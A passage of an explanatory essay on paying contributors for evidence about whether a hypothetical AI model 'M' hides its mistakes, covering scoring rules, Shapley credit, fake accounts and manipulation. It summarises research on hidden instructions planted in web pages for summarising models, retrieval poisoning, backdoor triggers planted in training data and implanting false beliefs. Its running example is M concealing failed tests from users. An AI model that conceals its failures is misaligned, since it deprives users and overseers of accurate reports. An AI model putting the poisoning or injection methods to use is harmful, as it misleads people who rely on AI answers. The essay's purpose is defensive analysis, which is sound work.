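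Both problems fade with enough separate evidence from other people. Until then, the sponsor can't make up for the missing evidence by using a more capable model or asking the same model several times.

### Scoring sources before a model summarises them

A search engine that writes AI summaries has a similar difficulty, because it can't audit the web pages it draws on and their authors want it to repeat their claims. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies the multi-question version of peer prediction to decide which pages the model may use, so the reward is a place in the summary instead of money.

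To score a page, a language model writes a draft from the other pages and splits it into short factual claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The page's score is its agreement with other pages on the same claim, minus its agreement with them across different claims. The system drops every page that scores below a threshold and writes the summary from the rest. Because the claims come from the other pages, a page's author can't choose the claims used to score it. To save computation, the system can split the pages into two groups and score each group on claims from the other.

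Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,100 questions from one dataset and 1,299 from another. For each question, a model wrote four faithful versions of the reference answer, plus a correct but very short answer, a deceptive one, and one with hidden instructions for the summarising model to ignore everything else. An ordinary summary gave the right answer for 25.1% of questions in the first dataset and 15.6% in the second. Keeping only claims that most sources supported raised these figures to 38.6% and 38.4%, and using the new scores raised them to 72.3% and 77.1%.

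The scores also worked against a group of four pages written to contradict every claim. Scoring pages by agreement with the majority ranked these four highest, and only 9.5% of answers were right. Subtracting agreement across claims gave them scores close to zero, and 74.2% of answers were right.

These are large improvements, but the test favoured the method. Most pages in the main experiment were paraphrases of the right answer, so agreement was a good guide to the truth. The researchers found only 43 suitable questions with real web pages, and added hidden instructions to one inaccurate page for each. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. The pages with hidden instructions scored far below the rest, but deceptive pages averaged 0.047, barely below the average of 0.049 for the weakest group of truthful pages.

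The method also penalises short pages. A page that takes a position on few claims has few chances to agree with others, and the short, correct pages in the main experiment scored 0.039 and 0.053 on average, below the threshold of 0.06. An extract from M's logs is short and covers a single session, so it could fail for the same reason.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-copies break the assumption of independence, and suggest removing them first. They also acknowledge that if ten pages say one thing and an equally credible page says the opposite, the method gives no reason to prefer the single page. Giving more weight to sources with a good record could help, but somebody has to establish that record. Suppose nine articles repeat, each in its own words, the developer's assurance that M reports its failures, and a tenth document contains the log extract. The nine support one another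 and the tenth contradicts them, so the system drops the tenth and writes its summary without the only evidence that would have changed the belief about M.

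## Dividing one payment among many contributors

The logarithmic rule can pay very different amounts for equally strong evidence. With b at $100, the first of two independent extracts from M's logs earns an expected $91.94 and the second $22.63. If the second is a copy of the first, it earns nothing. When Ana and Ben both submit on the same morning, the one who submits a few minutes earlier can earn most or all of the money.

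A sponsor who doesn't want to pay for speed or luck can wait until submissions close, then divide the total payment using a rule that ignores the order in which they arrived.

### Leave-one-out credit

One such rule pays for what the sponsor would have lost without each submission. Write N for the set of all submissions, and v(S) for what the sponsor would pay in total if the AI system had read only the submissions in S. The leave-one-out credit for submission i is

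v(N) − v(N without i).

This method requires only one extra run of the AI system per submission. But it fails when Ana and Ben hold copies of the same extract. Without Ana's copy, Ben's still takes the belief to 0.60, and vice versa, so neither earns anything. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that if a platform dropped both contributors for having no value, it would lose everything they had contributed.

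With complements, the error is overpayment instead. If Ana has the test log and Ben has M's message to the user, removing either piece of evidence returns the belief to 0.50. Each of them therefore earns the full $69.31, and the sponsor pays $138.63 for information worth half that.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a submission's contribution over every order in which the submissions could have arrived. With n submissions, the share of submission i is

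φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of submissions that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the submissions in S come before i.

With two people there are only two orders, so each person's share is the average of what they would earn by going first and by going second:

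| What Ana and Ben hold | Payment by order (first, second) | Leave-one-out (each) | Shapley value (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one extract | $38.19, $0 | $0 | $19.10 |
| Two independent extracts | $91.94, $22.63 | $22.63 | $57.29 |
| The test log and M's message | $0, $69.31 | $69.31 | $34.66 |

These are expected amounts. The sponsor divides the actual payment in the same way. If the audit confirms the claim, the two holders of the copied extract receive $54.93 each, and if it refutes the claim, they owe $34.66 each.

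Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, v(N).
- Symmetry: two submissions that add the same amount to every set of other submissions earn the same.
- Null player: a submission that never adds anything earns nothing.
- Additivity: the share for two claims together is the sum of the shares for each claim.

Leave-one-out credit has the last three properties but not efficiency, so it paid nothing for the copied extract and double for the log and the message.

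The Shapley value has disadvantages for a sponsor too. Ana's $38.19 falls to $19.10 if Ben submits the same extract a week later, whereas under the logarithmic rule nothing that happens later affects her payment. Nobody knows their share until submissions close. Ana also has no reason to hurry, which is a drawback if the sponsor has to decide soon whether to release M.

### The cost of computing it

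To find v(S), the sponsor has to give the AI system exactly the submissions in S and read its belief. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n submissions needs its own run. For 20 submissions, that is 1,048,576 runs, not counting repeated runs to average out noise in the readings.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan used GPT-4o to summarise eight product reviews in answer to a shopper's question and valued each review by its effect on the quality of the summary. Producing one summary and four quality ratings for each of the 255 non-empty subsets of reviews cost about $1.30 per question, or half a cent per subset. At that rate, 20 submissions about M, which have over a million subsets, would cost around $5,300 to process. The sponsor expects to pay contributors at most $50 in total.

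The usual shortcut is permutation sampling. The sponsor draws a random order, adds the submissions one at a time, notes how much each changes the payment, and averages over N such orders. The estimates are right on average. If no submission's contribution can vary by more than R from one order to another, then with probability at least 1 − η every estimate lies within

R √( ln(2n/η) / (2N) )

of the true share. For 20 submissions, a range of $100 and 95% confidence, 1,000 orders give an error of at most $5.78 and take up to 20,000 runs. The error shrinks only with the square root of N, so getting it below $1 takes about 33,400 orders and up to 668,000 runs, not far short of the exact calculation. The formula describes the worst case, and the actual error is usually smaller.

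### Crediting training data and retrieved documents

In machine learning, this approach goes back to Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019. They valued a training example by how much it improves a model's performance, averaged over random subsets of the other examples. Computing this directly requires training a new model for every subset. To reduce computation, their sampling method adds examples in random orders and stops partway through each order once further examples hardly change the result. In-Run Data Shapley, from 2025, avoids retraining by adding up each example's estimated effect during a single training run.

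Documents that a model reads while answering are easier to credit, because the model stays fixed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested rules for dividing this credit on 48 questions about 24 Amazon products. For one question, about the quality of a game controller, the exact Shapley values of the eight reviews ranged from 0.17, for a review mostly about shipping and gifts, to 1.83, for one that compared the controller with other versions. Across the questions, equal splits differed from the exact values by more than 150% on average, and splits based on each review's relevance to the question differed by more than 30%.

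Cluster Shapley groups reviews with similar content, computes exact Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value equally among its members. If eight reviews form four groups, the model processes 15 subsets instead of 255. To reach the same accuracy, Cluster Shapley needed significantly fewer evaluations than permutation sampling or Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets.

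*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) calculates Shapley values without rerunning the model on subsets of sources. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of its highest scores on each point, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. For example, if two sources support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, they split the first 0.6 equally and the higher-scoring source gets the remaining 0.3, for shares of 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

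MaxShapley was tested on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. On one of the three datasets, the overlap between MaxShapley's top sources and the human labels was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens the exact calculation needed. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

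The exact calculation was an imperfect standard because it relied on a language-model judge to score whole answers. Over ten runs, the judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same to human readers. MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact calculation did on two of the three datasets.

MaxShapley's shortcut, however, does not suit claims like the one about M. It counts only the best source for each key point, so a second, independent extract adds no value, even though it should raise the belief from 0.60 to 0.90. Patel and colleagues leave credit for corroboration to future work. The test log and M's message would also earn little, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. A sponsor who pays for changes in belief still has to run the system on subsets of the documents, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG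 with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that this is feasible only when there are few of them.

### A scheme that pays publishers

ProRata (2025), which runs the AI answer engine Gist, promises content owners half the revenue when Gist uses their work in an answer. Its chief executive, Bill Gross, gave Caltech Alumni an example in which a shipping company pays $5 for a click on its advertisement, and *Time* and *The Atlantic* split $2.50. In practice, the company pools each month's advertising and subscription revenue and divides it in proportion to each partner's contributions. A partner's statement lists how many answers used its work and the average percentage of each answer it supplied. ProRata says more than 500 publishers had licensed their content to Gist by June 2025.

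ProRata's Josh Freeman told Newstex, a licensing partner, that a publisher's share depends on how much of the answer rests on claims in its content. The company keeps the details of its method secret, so outsiders can't check how it divides credit when two publishers make the same claim. A publisher's share of an answer also doesn't measure how much its content changed the conclusion. An answer about M might draw mostly on a long report about M's general reliability and take only one sentence from the short log extract that tripled the probability.

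Other companies have also begun paying for use. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google was expanding such a scheme. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) described a collective that pays publishers for content used in AI search. How to measure the value of that content was still an open question in October 2026, as Pachal (2026) wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*.

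### Opening a second account

The Shapley value treats every account as a separate contributor. Suppose Ana and Ben hold the same extract and each expect $19.10. If Ana submits it again from a second account, the sponsor credits each of the three submissions with a third of $38.19, so Ana collects $25.46 and Ben $12.73. With nine accounts, Ana would collect $34.37. In general, if n people hold the extract and one of them uses k accounts, her payment grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). If Ben opens as many accounts as Ana, their shares are equal again, but the sponsor has more submissions to process.

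Copying also takes money from people with evidence of their own. Say Ana and Chloe hold independent extracts, worth $57.29 each. If Ana submits hers from two accounts, there are six possible orders:

- Chloe comes first in two of them and adds $91.94. In the other four she adds $22.63. Her average falls to $45.73.
- Each of Ana's accounts comes first in two orders and adds $91.94. In one order it comes second, right after Chloe, and adds $22.63. In the other three it adds nothing. Its average is $34.42, so Ana collects $68.84.

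Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that submitting the same evidence twice never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment, provided that a contribution is worth no more to a larger group than to a smaller one within it.

Complements instead give people a reason to split their evidence. Ana could cut the test log into two halves that are useless apart and submit them from separate accounts. The sponsor would then need all three pieces to settle the question, so each would earn a third of $69.31, and Ana's total would rise from $34.66 to $46.21. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use an example of this kind in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no scheme can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and stop people from ever gaining by opening more accounts.

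If earlier submissions are public, Ben can copy Ana's extract and take half her payment, whereas payment by order would give a late copy nothing. A sponsor who uses the Shapley value should therefore keep submissions hidden until the deadline.

### Rules that resist copying

Leave-one-out credit gives Ana no reason to submit a second copy of her extract, because doing so would reduce her payment to zero. But her payment would also fall to zero if someone else submitted a copy, whether by coincidence or out of spite.

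The Banzhaf value is a milder alternative. It averages a submission's contribution over all subsets of the others, weighting every subset equally. When Ana and Ben hold the same extract, each earns $19.10, as before. If Ana opens a second account, each of the three accounts earns a quarter of $38.19, or $9.55, so she still collects $19.10. With a third account, her total falls to $14.32. Han and colleagues prove that one extra copy never changes the copier's Banzhaf payment. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) reports that the Banzhaf value is also the most robust to noisy scores among rules of this family, which is an advantage when a language model supplies the beliefs.

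The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency, so the payments may not add up to the full value of the information. After Ana opens her second account, the sponsor pays $28.64 for information worth $38.19. The whole difference comes from Ben's share, which falls from $19.10 to $9.55. Ana can't profit directly, but she can halve a rival's pay without reducing her own. If the sponsor scales the payments back up to $38.19, Ana's two accounts receive $25.46 again.

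Another approach is to value a dataset by its diversity, which copies do not increase. Burnat and Davidson note that contributors can still get around this by submitting paraphrases or splitting their datasets.

Their own proposal groups submissions that look like copies, keeps one representative of each group, calculates Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value among its members. They tested it on an artificial classification task with eight data providers, one of whom submitted copies from several accounts. The cheater earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping didn't help when the cheater divided different data among three accounts. The cheater then earned 1.60 times the honest amount without grouping and 1.61 times with it.

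The results also depended on how similar two items had to be for the system to merge them. On news articles, a similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower stopped the attack, while higher thresholds let the cheater earn up to 1.78 times the honest amount. On one set of images, the threshold had to be at least 0.90. Wrong merges can do more harm than having no defence. When the system often merged unrelated items and split each group's value equally among accounts, the cheater earned 2.46 times the honest amount.

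For M, merging would protect Chloe from Ana's second account, but it wouldn't protect Ben. He and Ana hold the same extract, so all three of their accounts fall into one group, and an equal split by account gives Ana $25.46 again. To prevent this, the sponsor has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Merging can also discard good evidence. Two independent extracts may look similar because each has a failed test and a cheerful closing message. If the sponsor keeps only one of them, the belief stops at 0.60 instead of reaching 0.90.

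A fee or an identity check may be simpler. Ana's second account earns her only about $6, so she won't open it if doing so costs more than that. The gain is proportional to b, so the cost has to rise with b.

### The conflict with truthful reporting

When contributors submit probabilities instead of evidence, paying for marginal contributions can make them misreport. Suppose the sponsor gives Ana's log score twice the weight when Ben turns out to be badly wrong, because her forecast is more useful in that case. Ben has reported 0.90, so he is badly wrong only if the claim is false, and Ana's score counts double only then. If Ana believes the probability is 0.60, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 0.6 / (0.6 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.43.

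*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) uses a general form of this result, which Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proved in 2008. A payment rule is called normal if an improvement in one forecaster's score never raises anybody else's payment. Under the assumptions of the proof, a rule that is both truthful and normal must be additively separable, meaning that each payment is a sum of terms that each depend on only one forecaster's score. If the payments must also add up to a fixed budget and treat everyone alike, the only possible rule gives each forecaster an equal share of the budget, adjusted up or down by the difference between her own score and the average of the others'.

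A separable rule can't pay people their marginal contributions, because those depend on how each person's information combines with everyone else's. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report 0.60, their scores are equal and a separable rule pays them equally, even if Ana and Ben hold copies of the same extract and only Chloe's is new. To pay Chloe more, the sponsor has to give up truthfulness, normality or one of the other conditions.

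Vitali and Pinson chose truthfulness, and their test shows the drawback of that choice. Nine forecasting models predicted the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms for a shared reward of £100 a day. One model received large weights in the combined forecast, which suggests it supplied something the others lacked, but it came eighth in total pay. Another earned almost as much as the best-paid model, although it had low weights for most of the year in two of the three quantities it forecast. In any one month, the highest and lowest rewards differed by only 1 to 3%, so contributors had little reason to improve their forecasts.

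A sponsor who collects evidence can score the combined belief instead of each person's own. In this setting, Conitzer proves that the Shapley value makes honest reporting the best strategy if the others are honest, everyone starts from the same prior, and the mechanism draws the right conclusion from any set of reports. This holds because payment by order makes honesty the best strategy for each fixed order, and the Shapley value is an average of those payments.

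The guarantee holds only while Ana doesn't know what the others have. Suppose she and Ben hold independent extracts, and she sees his and submits both as her own. She would earn $114.57 by going first and $22.63 by going second, so her share, the average of the two, rises from $57.29 to $68.60, and Ben's falls to $45.97. Under leave-one-out credit, she would earn $22.63 whether or not she copied Ben's extract. Conitzer proves that honesty remains the best strategy under that rule even for someone who knows everybody else's evidence. Leave-one-out credit therefore gives the stronger guarantee of truthfulness, and it also pays nothing for a duplicated extract.

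## Fabricated evidence, planted errors, fake accounts and outside interests

Conitzer's proofs, like those for the logarithmic rule, assume that each contributor submits genuine evidence, uses a single account, changes the belief only through the scheme and cares only about the sponsor's payments. Contributors who don't fit these assumptions can make money without telling the sponsor anything new, or can deliberately mislead it.

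### Planted errors

Suppose the sponsor has accepted the log extract and the belief about M is correctly at 0.60. Dan publishes a false maintenance report on a web page that the AI system reads. The report attributes the failure in the extract to a broken test, and the belief falls to 0.20. Dan then submits proof that the report is false. The belief returns to 0.60, and he expects to earn $38.19.

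If Dan had submitted the false report to the sponsor himself, he would have expected to lose $38.19 on the first move, and the two payments would have cancelled whatever the audit found. But the telescoping sum protects the sponsor only if each contributor starts from the belief that the previous one left. Here the belief fell between two submissions, so nobody paid for the fall. The sponsor's total bill is

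b[s(final belief) − s(starting belief)] − b × (the change in score that happened outside the scheme).

The last term is negative on average when outsiders make the belief worse, so subtracting it increases what the sponsor pays. If Dan repeats the trick ten times and the audit confirms the claim, he collects $1,098.61, although the sponsor thought it could lose at most $160.94.

Waiting for the audit before paying Dan doesn't help, because his correction is genuine. He gets the same $38.19 immediately if he is paid for the shift alone, and he gets it on average in a self-resolving market if later contributors also put the probability at 0.60.

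A single false article can mislead an AI system that searches the web. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It could still find the true articles and had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading, but it hardly searched more than before. The accuracy of a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and had only a basic prompt, so a current system with better instructions may be harder to mislead. The attacker also has to control the top result, which is hard on a popular topic but easier on an obscure claim about M.

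More correct sources on the same point reduce the damage a planted document does. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a planted document worked less often as the number of correct documents rose from one to five, though it remained effective.

Planted text can mislead a system even when it is accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the system was researching. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3. Someone who wanted to lower the belief about M could publish accurate figures on how rarely it hides mistakes in short tasks, and a fact-checker would find no errors in them.

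Documents planted in training data take longer to affect a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much clean text. False beliefs seem harder to plant than triggers. When Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on one document for each false fact, it believed 8% of the facts. With 100 documents per fact it believed 28%, and with 500 it believed 32%.

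An outsider also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates from simulated comments that a comment someone tries to post on a randomly chosen web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts. Dan would do better to target the pages that the system retrieves, where he can see the effect within hours.

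But if planted text gets into the training data, the sponsor may have trouble removing its effects. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) found that further training on plausible misinformation could reverse more than half of a model's correct answers without lowering its overall performance, so an ordinary benchmark might not reveal the problem. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game that depended on their yes-or-no answers, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Training on the truth then restored the direct answers, but not the decisions in the game. A model whose stated belief about M has returned to 0.60 may therefore still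 give bad advice about releasing M.

The most reliable defence against Dan is to let the AI system read only what contributors submit. Web pages would then also have to be submitted with a deposit, so Dan's first move would cost him as much as his second earns him. The drawback is that the sponsor has to pay for public evidence it could have read for free.

A cheaper option is to use a copy of the web saved before the sponsor announced the claim. But that excludes recent evidence, and the company that makes M may have anticipated the claim before the copy was saved. Replacing the usual payment for corrections with a small flat fee doesn't solve the problem either. If planting an error costs $10 and finding an honest one costs $50 in reading time, any fee high enough to attract honest readers also attracts people like Dan.

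### Contributors with a stake in the answer

Suppose a rival of the company that makes M knows that 0.20 is the right belief but pushes it to 0.60, with forged evidence or a one-sided selection of genuine extracts. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, it expects

0.2 × 109.86 − 0.8 × 69.31 = −$33.48.

So the push is worthwhile if the rival gains more than $33.48 from the higher belief. If b is $1,900, the amount that makes a $200 search of the logs worthwhile, the rival would have to gain more than $636. If the sponsor pays only for the shift in belief, the rival loses nothing and also collects $38.19. In a self-resolving market, the rival loses money only if later contributors bring the belief back down.

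A smaller change in the belief can be enough. The sponsor releases M only if the belief is below 0.25, so the rival can block the release by moving the belief from 0.20 to 0.26, at an expected cost of 99 cents.

Small lies cost little under any smooth proper scoring rule. The expected score is flat at its peak, so the cost of a small lie grows roughly with the square of its size, while the outside gain may grow in direct proportion. A person who gains 10 cents for each percentage point that the belief rises does best to push it from 0.20 to 0.217. At $1 per point, the best target is 0.447, or 0.217 again if the sponsor also raises b tenfold.

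Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget can rule out such distortion when contributors have their own interest in the decision. In their example, a city asks n experts for the chance of a hurricane and spends on flood barriers in proportion to the average answer. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case distortion in spending is at least

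(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, and ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the average probability. More experts reduce the distortion, provided that they don't bring more outside interests with them.

The sponsor can also replace the fixed cutoff at 0.25 with a more gradual decision. If it released M to fewer users as the belief rose, pushing the belief from 0.20 to 0.26 would benefit the rival much less. Wüthrich and colleagues' mechanism concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports, and comes close to the lowest possible distortion for a family of gradual decisions.

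Bribery from outside is easier to prevent. In the paper's model, a construction company promises an expert a share of everything the city spends, including what the city would have spent without the bribe. A small share barely changes the expert's report, but the company has to pay it on the full amount. If the city's budget for accuracy payments is large enough compared with what the company stands to gain, the company can't profit from bribing anyone.

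### Whether other people correct the manipulation

Economists who favour prediction markets usually answer the worry about manipulation by arguing that it lets informed people profit from correcting it. Once the rival has pushed the belief to 0.60, anyone who knows that 0.20 is right expects to earn $33.48 by moving it back, exactly what the rival expects to lose. They could have earned nothing before the push. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with the facts and whose losses attract people who know more. A manipulator's purchase raises the price if nobody else responds, but people who expect manipulation have a reason to become informed and trade against it.

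*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this formally. The other traders know a manipulator is present but are unsure what price it wants. The more uncertain they are, the more accurate the price can become on average, because traders have more to gain from being informed. If they know which way the manipulator leans on average, they allow for that bias and it has no effect.

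Laboratory experiments on market manipulation have had mixed results. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson and colleagues, manipulators could not make prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the offers they would accept. In a 2010 experiment, single-minded and well-funded manipulators destroyed a market's ability to combine information.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested small manipulations in a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet with a currency they could donate to charity. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in some randomly chosen markets and lowered it by 5 in others, and left a third group alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

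In markets with at least the median number of traders, the gap shrank by 33% in a week, compared with 17% in the rest. It shrank by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others, though this difference was less certain statistically. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that traders learn partly from the price, so a false price can mislead them, and that a second source of probabilities makes them less dependent on it. A follow-up in 110 markets that paid out in dollars had broadly similar results, and each bet cost $15.72 on average.

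These findings limit Hanson's argument to manipulations that are worth correcting. Someone who moves the belief about M from 0.26 back to 0.20 expects to earn only 99 cents. A sponsor can hope that others will correct a push to 0.60, but a push just past the sponsor's cutoff will probably last.

Mistakes are also harder to correct when an AI system sets the belief. A trader who thinks a price is too high can bet against it, but a contributor who thinks an extract is forged has to submit something that convinces the system, which may require access to M's logs. If the sponsor removes source labels before the system reads a submission, the system also can't take the rival's motives into account.

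People with money at stake may try to influence the verdict as well. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute on the betting site over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. A contributor who has moved the belief about M from 0.20 to 0.60 is $179.18 better off if the auditors confirm the claim than if they refute it. That gives her a reason to argue for a broad definition of "hiding" a mistake, and the company that makes M has a much stronger reason to argue for a narrow one. The sponsor should therefore settle the definition before anyone submits evidence, and choose auditors who have no payments at stake.

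### Forged evidence

M's logs are plain text, so Dan can forge a convincing extract in minutes. His earnings depend on how the sponsor pays and whether he would have to cover a loss. The table assumes the forged extract moves the belief from 0.20 to 0.60. The last two columns are for a self-resolving market, which uses its closing belief instead of an audit.

| Who forges the extract | Paid for the shift alone | Paid after an audit | Market closes at 0.60 | Market closes at 0.20 |
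|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no information about M | $38.19 | −$33.48 | $38.19 | −$33.48 |
| The same person, if the sponsor excuses losses | $38.19 | $21.97 | $38.19 | $0 |
| Someone who rightly believes 0.60 but has no evidence to show | $38.19 | $38.19 | $38.19 | −$33.48 |

Payment after an audit deters ignorant forgers, but only if they pay their losses. It doesn't deter the person in the last row, because the audit checks whether the claim is true, not whether the extract is genuine. A former employee who remembers M hiding its mistakes, but kept no logs, would profit from forging some. The system's belief about M would be right, but the forgery would stay in the knowledge base, where it could distort beliefs about related claims. If Ben later submitted a genuine extract, the system would also count two extracts as evidence when it had only one extract and one person's memory.

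### Throwaway accounts

Hanson warned that without deposits, people can collect their winnings and leave their losses unpaid. One person can do this with spare accounts, and this limited liability rewards extreme bets. If Dan, who knows nothing about M, pushes the belief from 0.20 to 0.99, he expects to earn $31.99, because if the claim is false he leaves the loss unpaid and opens a new account.

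A partial deposit keeps ignorant people out but gives informed people a reason to exaggerate. If the most Dan can lose is $40, his blind bet no longer makes a profit. But Ana, who has found a genuine extract and puts the probability at 0.60, now expects $49.92 for moving the belief to 0.60 and $79.96 for moving it to 0.99. To make 0.60 her best choice, the deposit would have to be at least about $145, which is more than twice the $69.31 she could lose by being honest.

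Fake accounts do the most damage where payment depends on other people's reports. When the sponsor pays $20 per point for agreement beyond chance, careful reviewers of M's sessions earn $3.60 per session. If Dan controls both accounts in a pair, he can base both accounts' answers on the first letter of M's closing message and earn $10 on each.

Pairing reviewers at random reduces Dan's income but doesn't eliminate it. His accounts score 0.50 when paired with each other and average 0 when paired with an honest reviewer. If he owns a tenth of the accounts, each earns him $1 per session without his reading anything. If he owns a little over a quarter, each earns more per session than a careful reviewer does.

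In a self-resolving market, Dan could also supply all 23 searches that are supposed to separate a contributor from the closing report. He would then have written both the claim he is paid for and the answer that confirms it.

### Contributors who consult the same language model

Peer prediction can fail in the same way without fake accounts or collusion. If Ana and Ben both paste a session into the same language model and submit its verdict, they always agree, and the sponsor pays two people for one opinion. When half of the verdicts are "yes", each person earns $10 instead of the normal $3.60, even if the verdicts are no better than coin tosses.

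Honest reviewers can't earn as much by being careful. Suppose the model, like them, is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. A person who pastes the model's answer then earns $3.60 when paired with someone who reads and $10 when paired with someone else who pastes. If half the reviewers paste, they average $6.80 for a few seconds' work, while those who read still earn $3.60.

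In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their reviews. One contractor described seeing people use it "all the time". Those checking the work were instructed in an internal document not to use AI-detection programs, because they "are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They looked for signs such as repetitive wording and unusually fast work. The report relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it can't show how common the practice is. These contractors also weren't working under peer prediction, which would have given them a stronger reason to use AI.

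Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. Paying for agreement at least makes saboteurs lose money. A reviewer of M's sessions who reversed every honest answer would lose $3.60 per session instead of earning it.

If the sponsor knows which model people use, it can remove most of the reward for pasting. It runs that model on every session and compares Ana's answer with Ben's answers on other sessions where the model gave the same verdict. Two people who paste agree every time, both on the same session and on those other sessions, so they score 0. Two careful readers still score 0.115, or $2.30 per session, though they lose about a third of their pay. The method fails if people use a different model or a prompt that produces different verdicts.

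Machine-written submissions are less of a problem when the sponsor pays for evidence after an audit. A genuine extract from M's logs deserves the same payment whether a person or a program finds it, and text that adds nothing should earn nothing on average. Paying for the shift alone is much riskier. If readings scatter by 0.05, a blank page earns about $1.60 on average by chance, so a program that submitted 1,000 pages of filler could collect about $1,600.

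### What the defences cost

| Defence | Attacks it discourages | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Blind bets, and forgeries for claims that are probably false | Money tied up until the audit, which excludes poorer contributors | Planted errors, and manipulation by people with large outside stakes |
| Delayed payment | Forgeries that somebody exposes before payday | Contributors wait and may want more money | Errors nobody looks for |
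| Identity checks | Throwaway accounts | Loss of anonymity | Colluding people, and people who use the same model |
| Provenance checks | Forgeries and false reports | Staff time and access to the original records | Genuine evidence chosen to mislead |
| Reputation | Repeated small frauds | Newcomers earn less or need more checking | One large fraud by a trusted account |
| Random audits | Forgeries and collusion | The audits themselves, and large penalties | Attacks worth more than the penalty |

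Deposits and random checks work best together. Suppose the sponsor pays for the shift alone but traces a share ε of the extracts back to the original logs, and a forger who gets caught loses a deposit D and receives no payment. Forgery stops paying when

D > 38.19 × (1 − ε)/ε.

The deposit has to be about $344 if one extract in ten is checked, and about $115 if one in four is. These amounts account only for what a forger earns from the scheme. If the rival gains $10,000 by delaying M's release, the deposit would have to be about $90,000 with one extract in ten checked, which no ordinary contributor could afford.

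A delay puts little burden on the sponsor, but time alone doesn't correct errors. More than half of the distortion in Rasooly and Rozzi's markets remained after 60 days. A delay helps if the sponsor uses it to check evidence or pays someone else to check it.

Identity checks deter Dan from opening new accounts, but they may also deter the employee who has genuine logs from inside the company and could lose her job for sharing them. The sponsor could let an independent organisation confirm that she is a real person with only one account, without passing on her name. Relying on reputation also puts her at a disadvantage, because a whistleblower may have only one thing to submit and no record to support it. Reputation also protects poorly against the rival, since someone who expects to earn another $500 from a trusted account won't risk losing it for $38.19 but may well risk it for $10,000.

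Provenance checks test whether the evidence is genuine. The company that makes M could confirm whether an extract matches its records, but it has an interest in denying that damaging extracts match. The sponsor can instead run the same task on M again, which doesn't require the company's cooperation if M is publicly available. Failure to reproduce the behaviour doesn't prove forgery, however. For example, if M hides a mistake on a given task 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 repeats.

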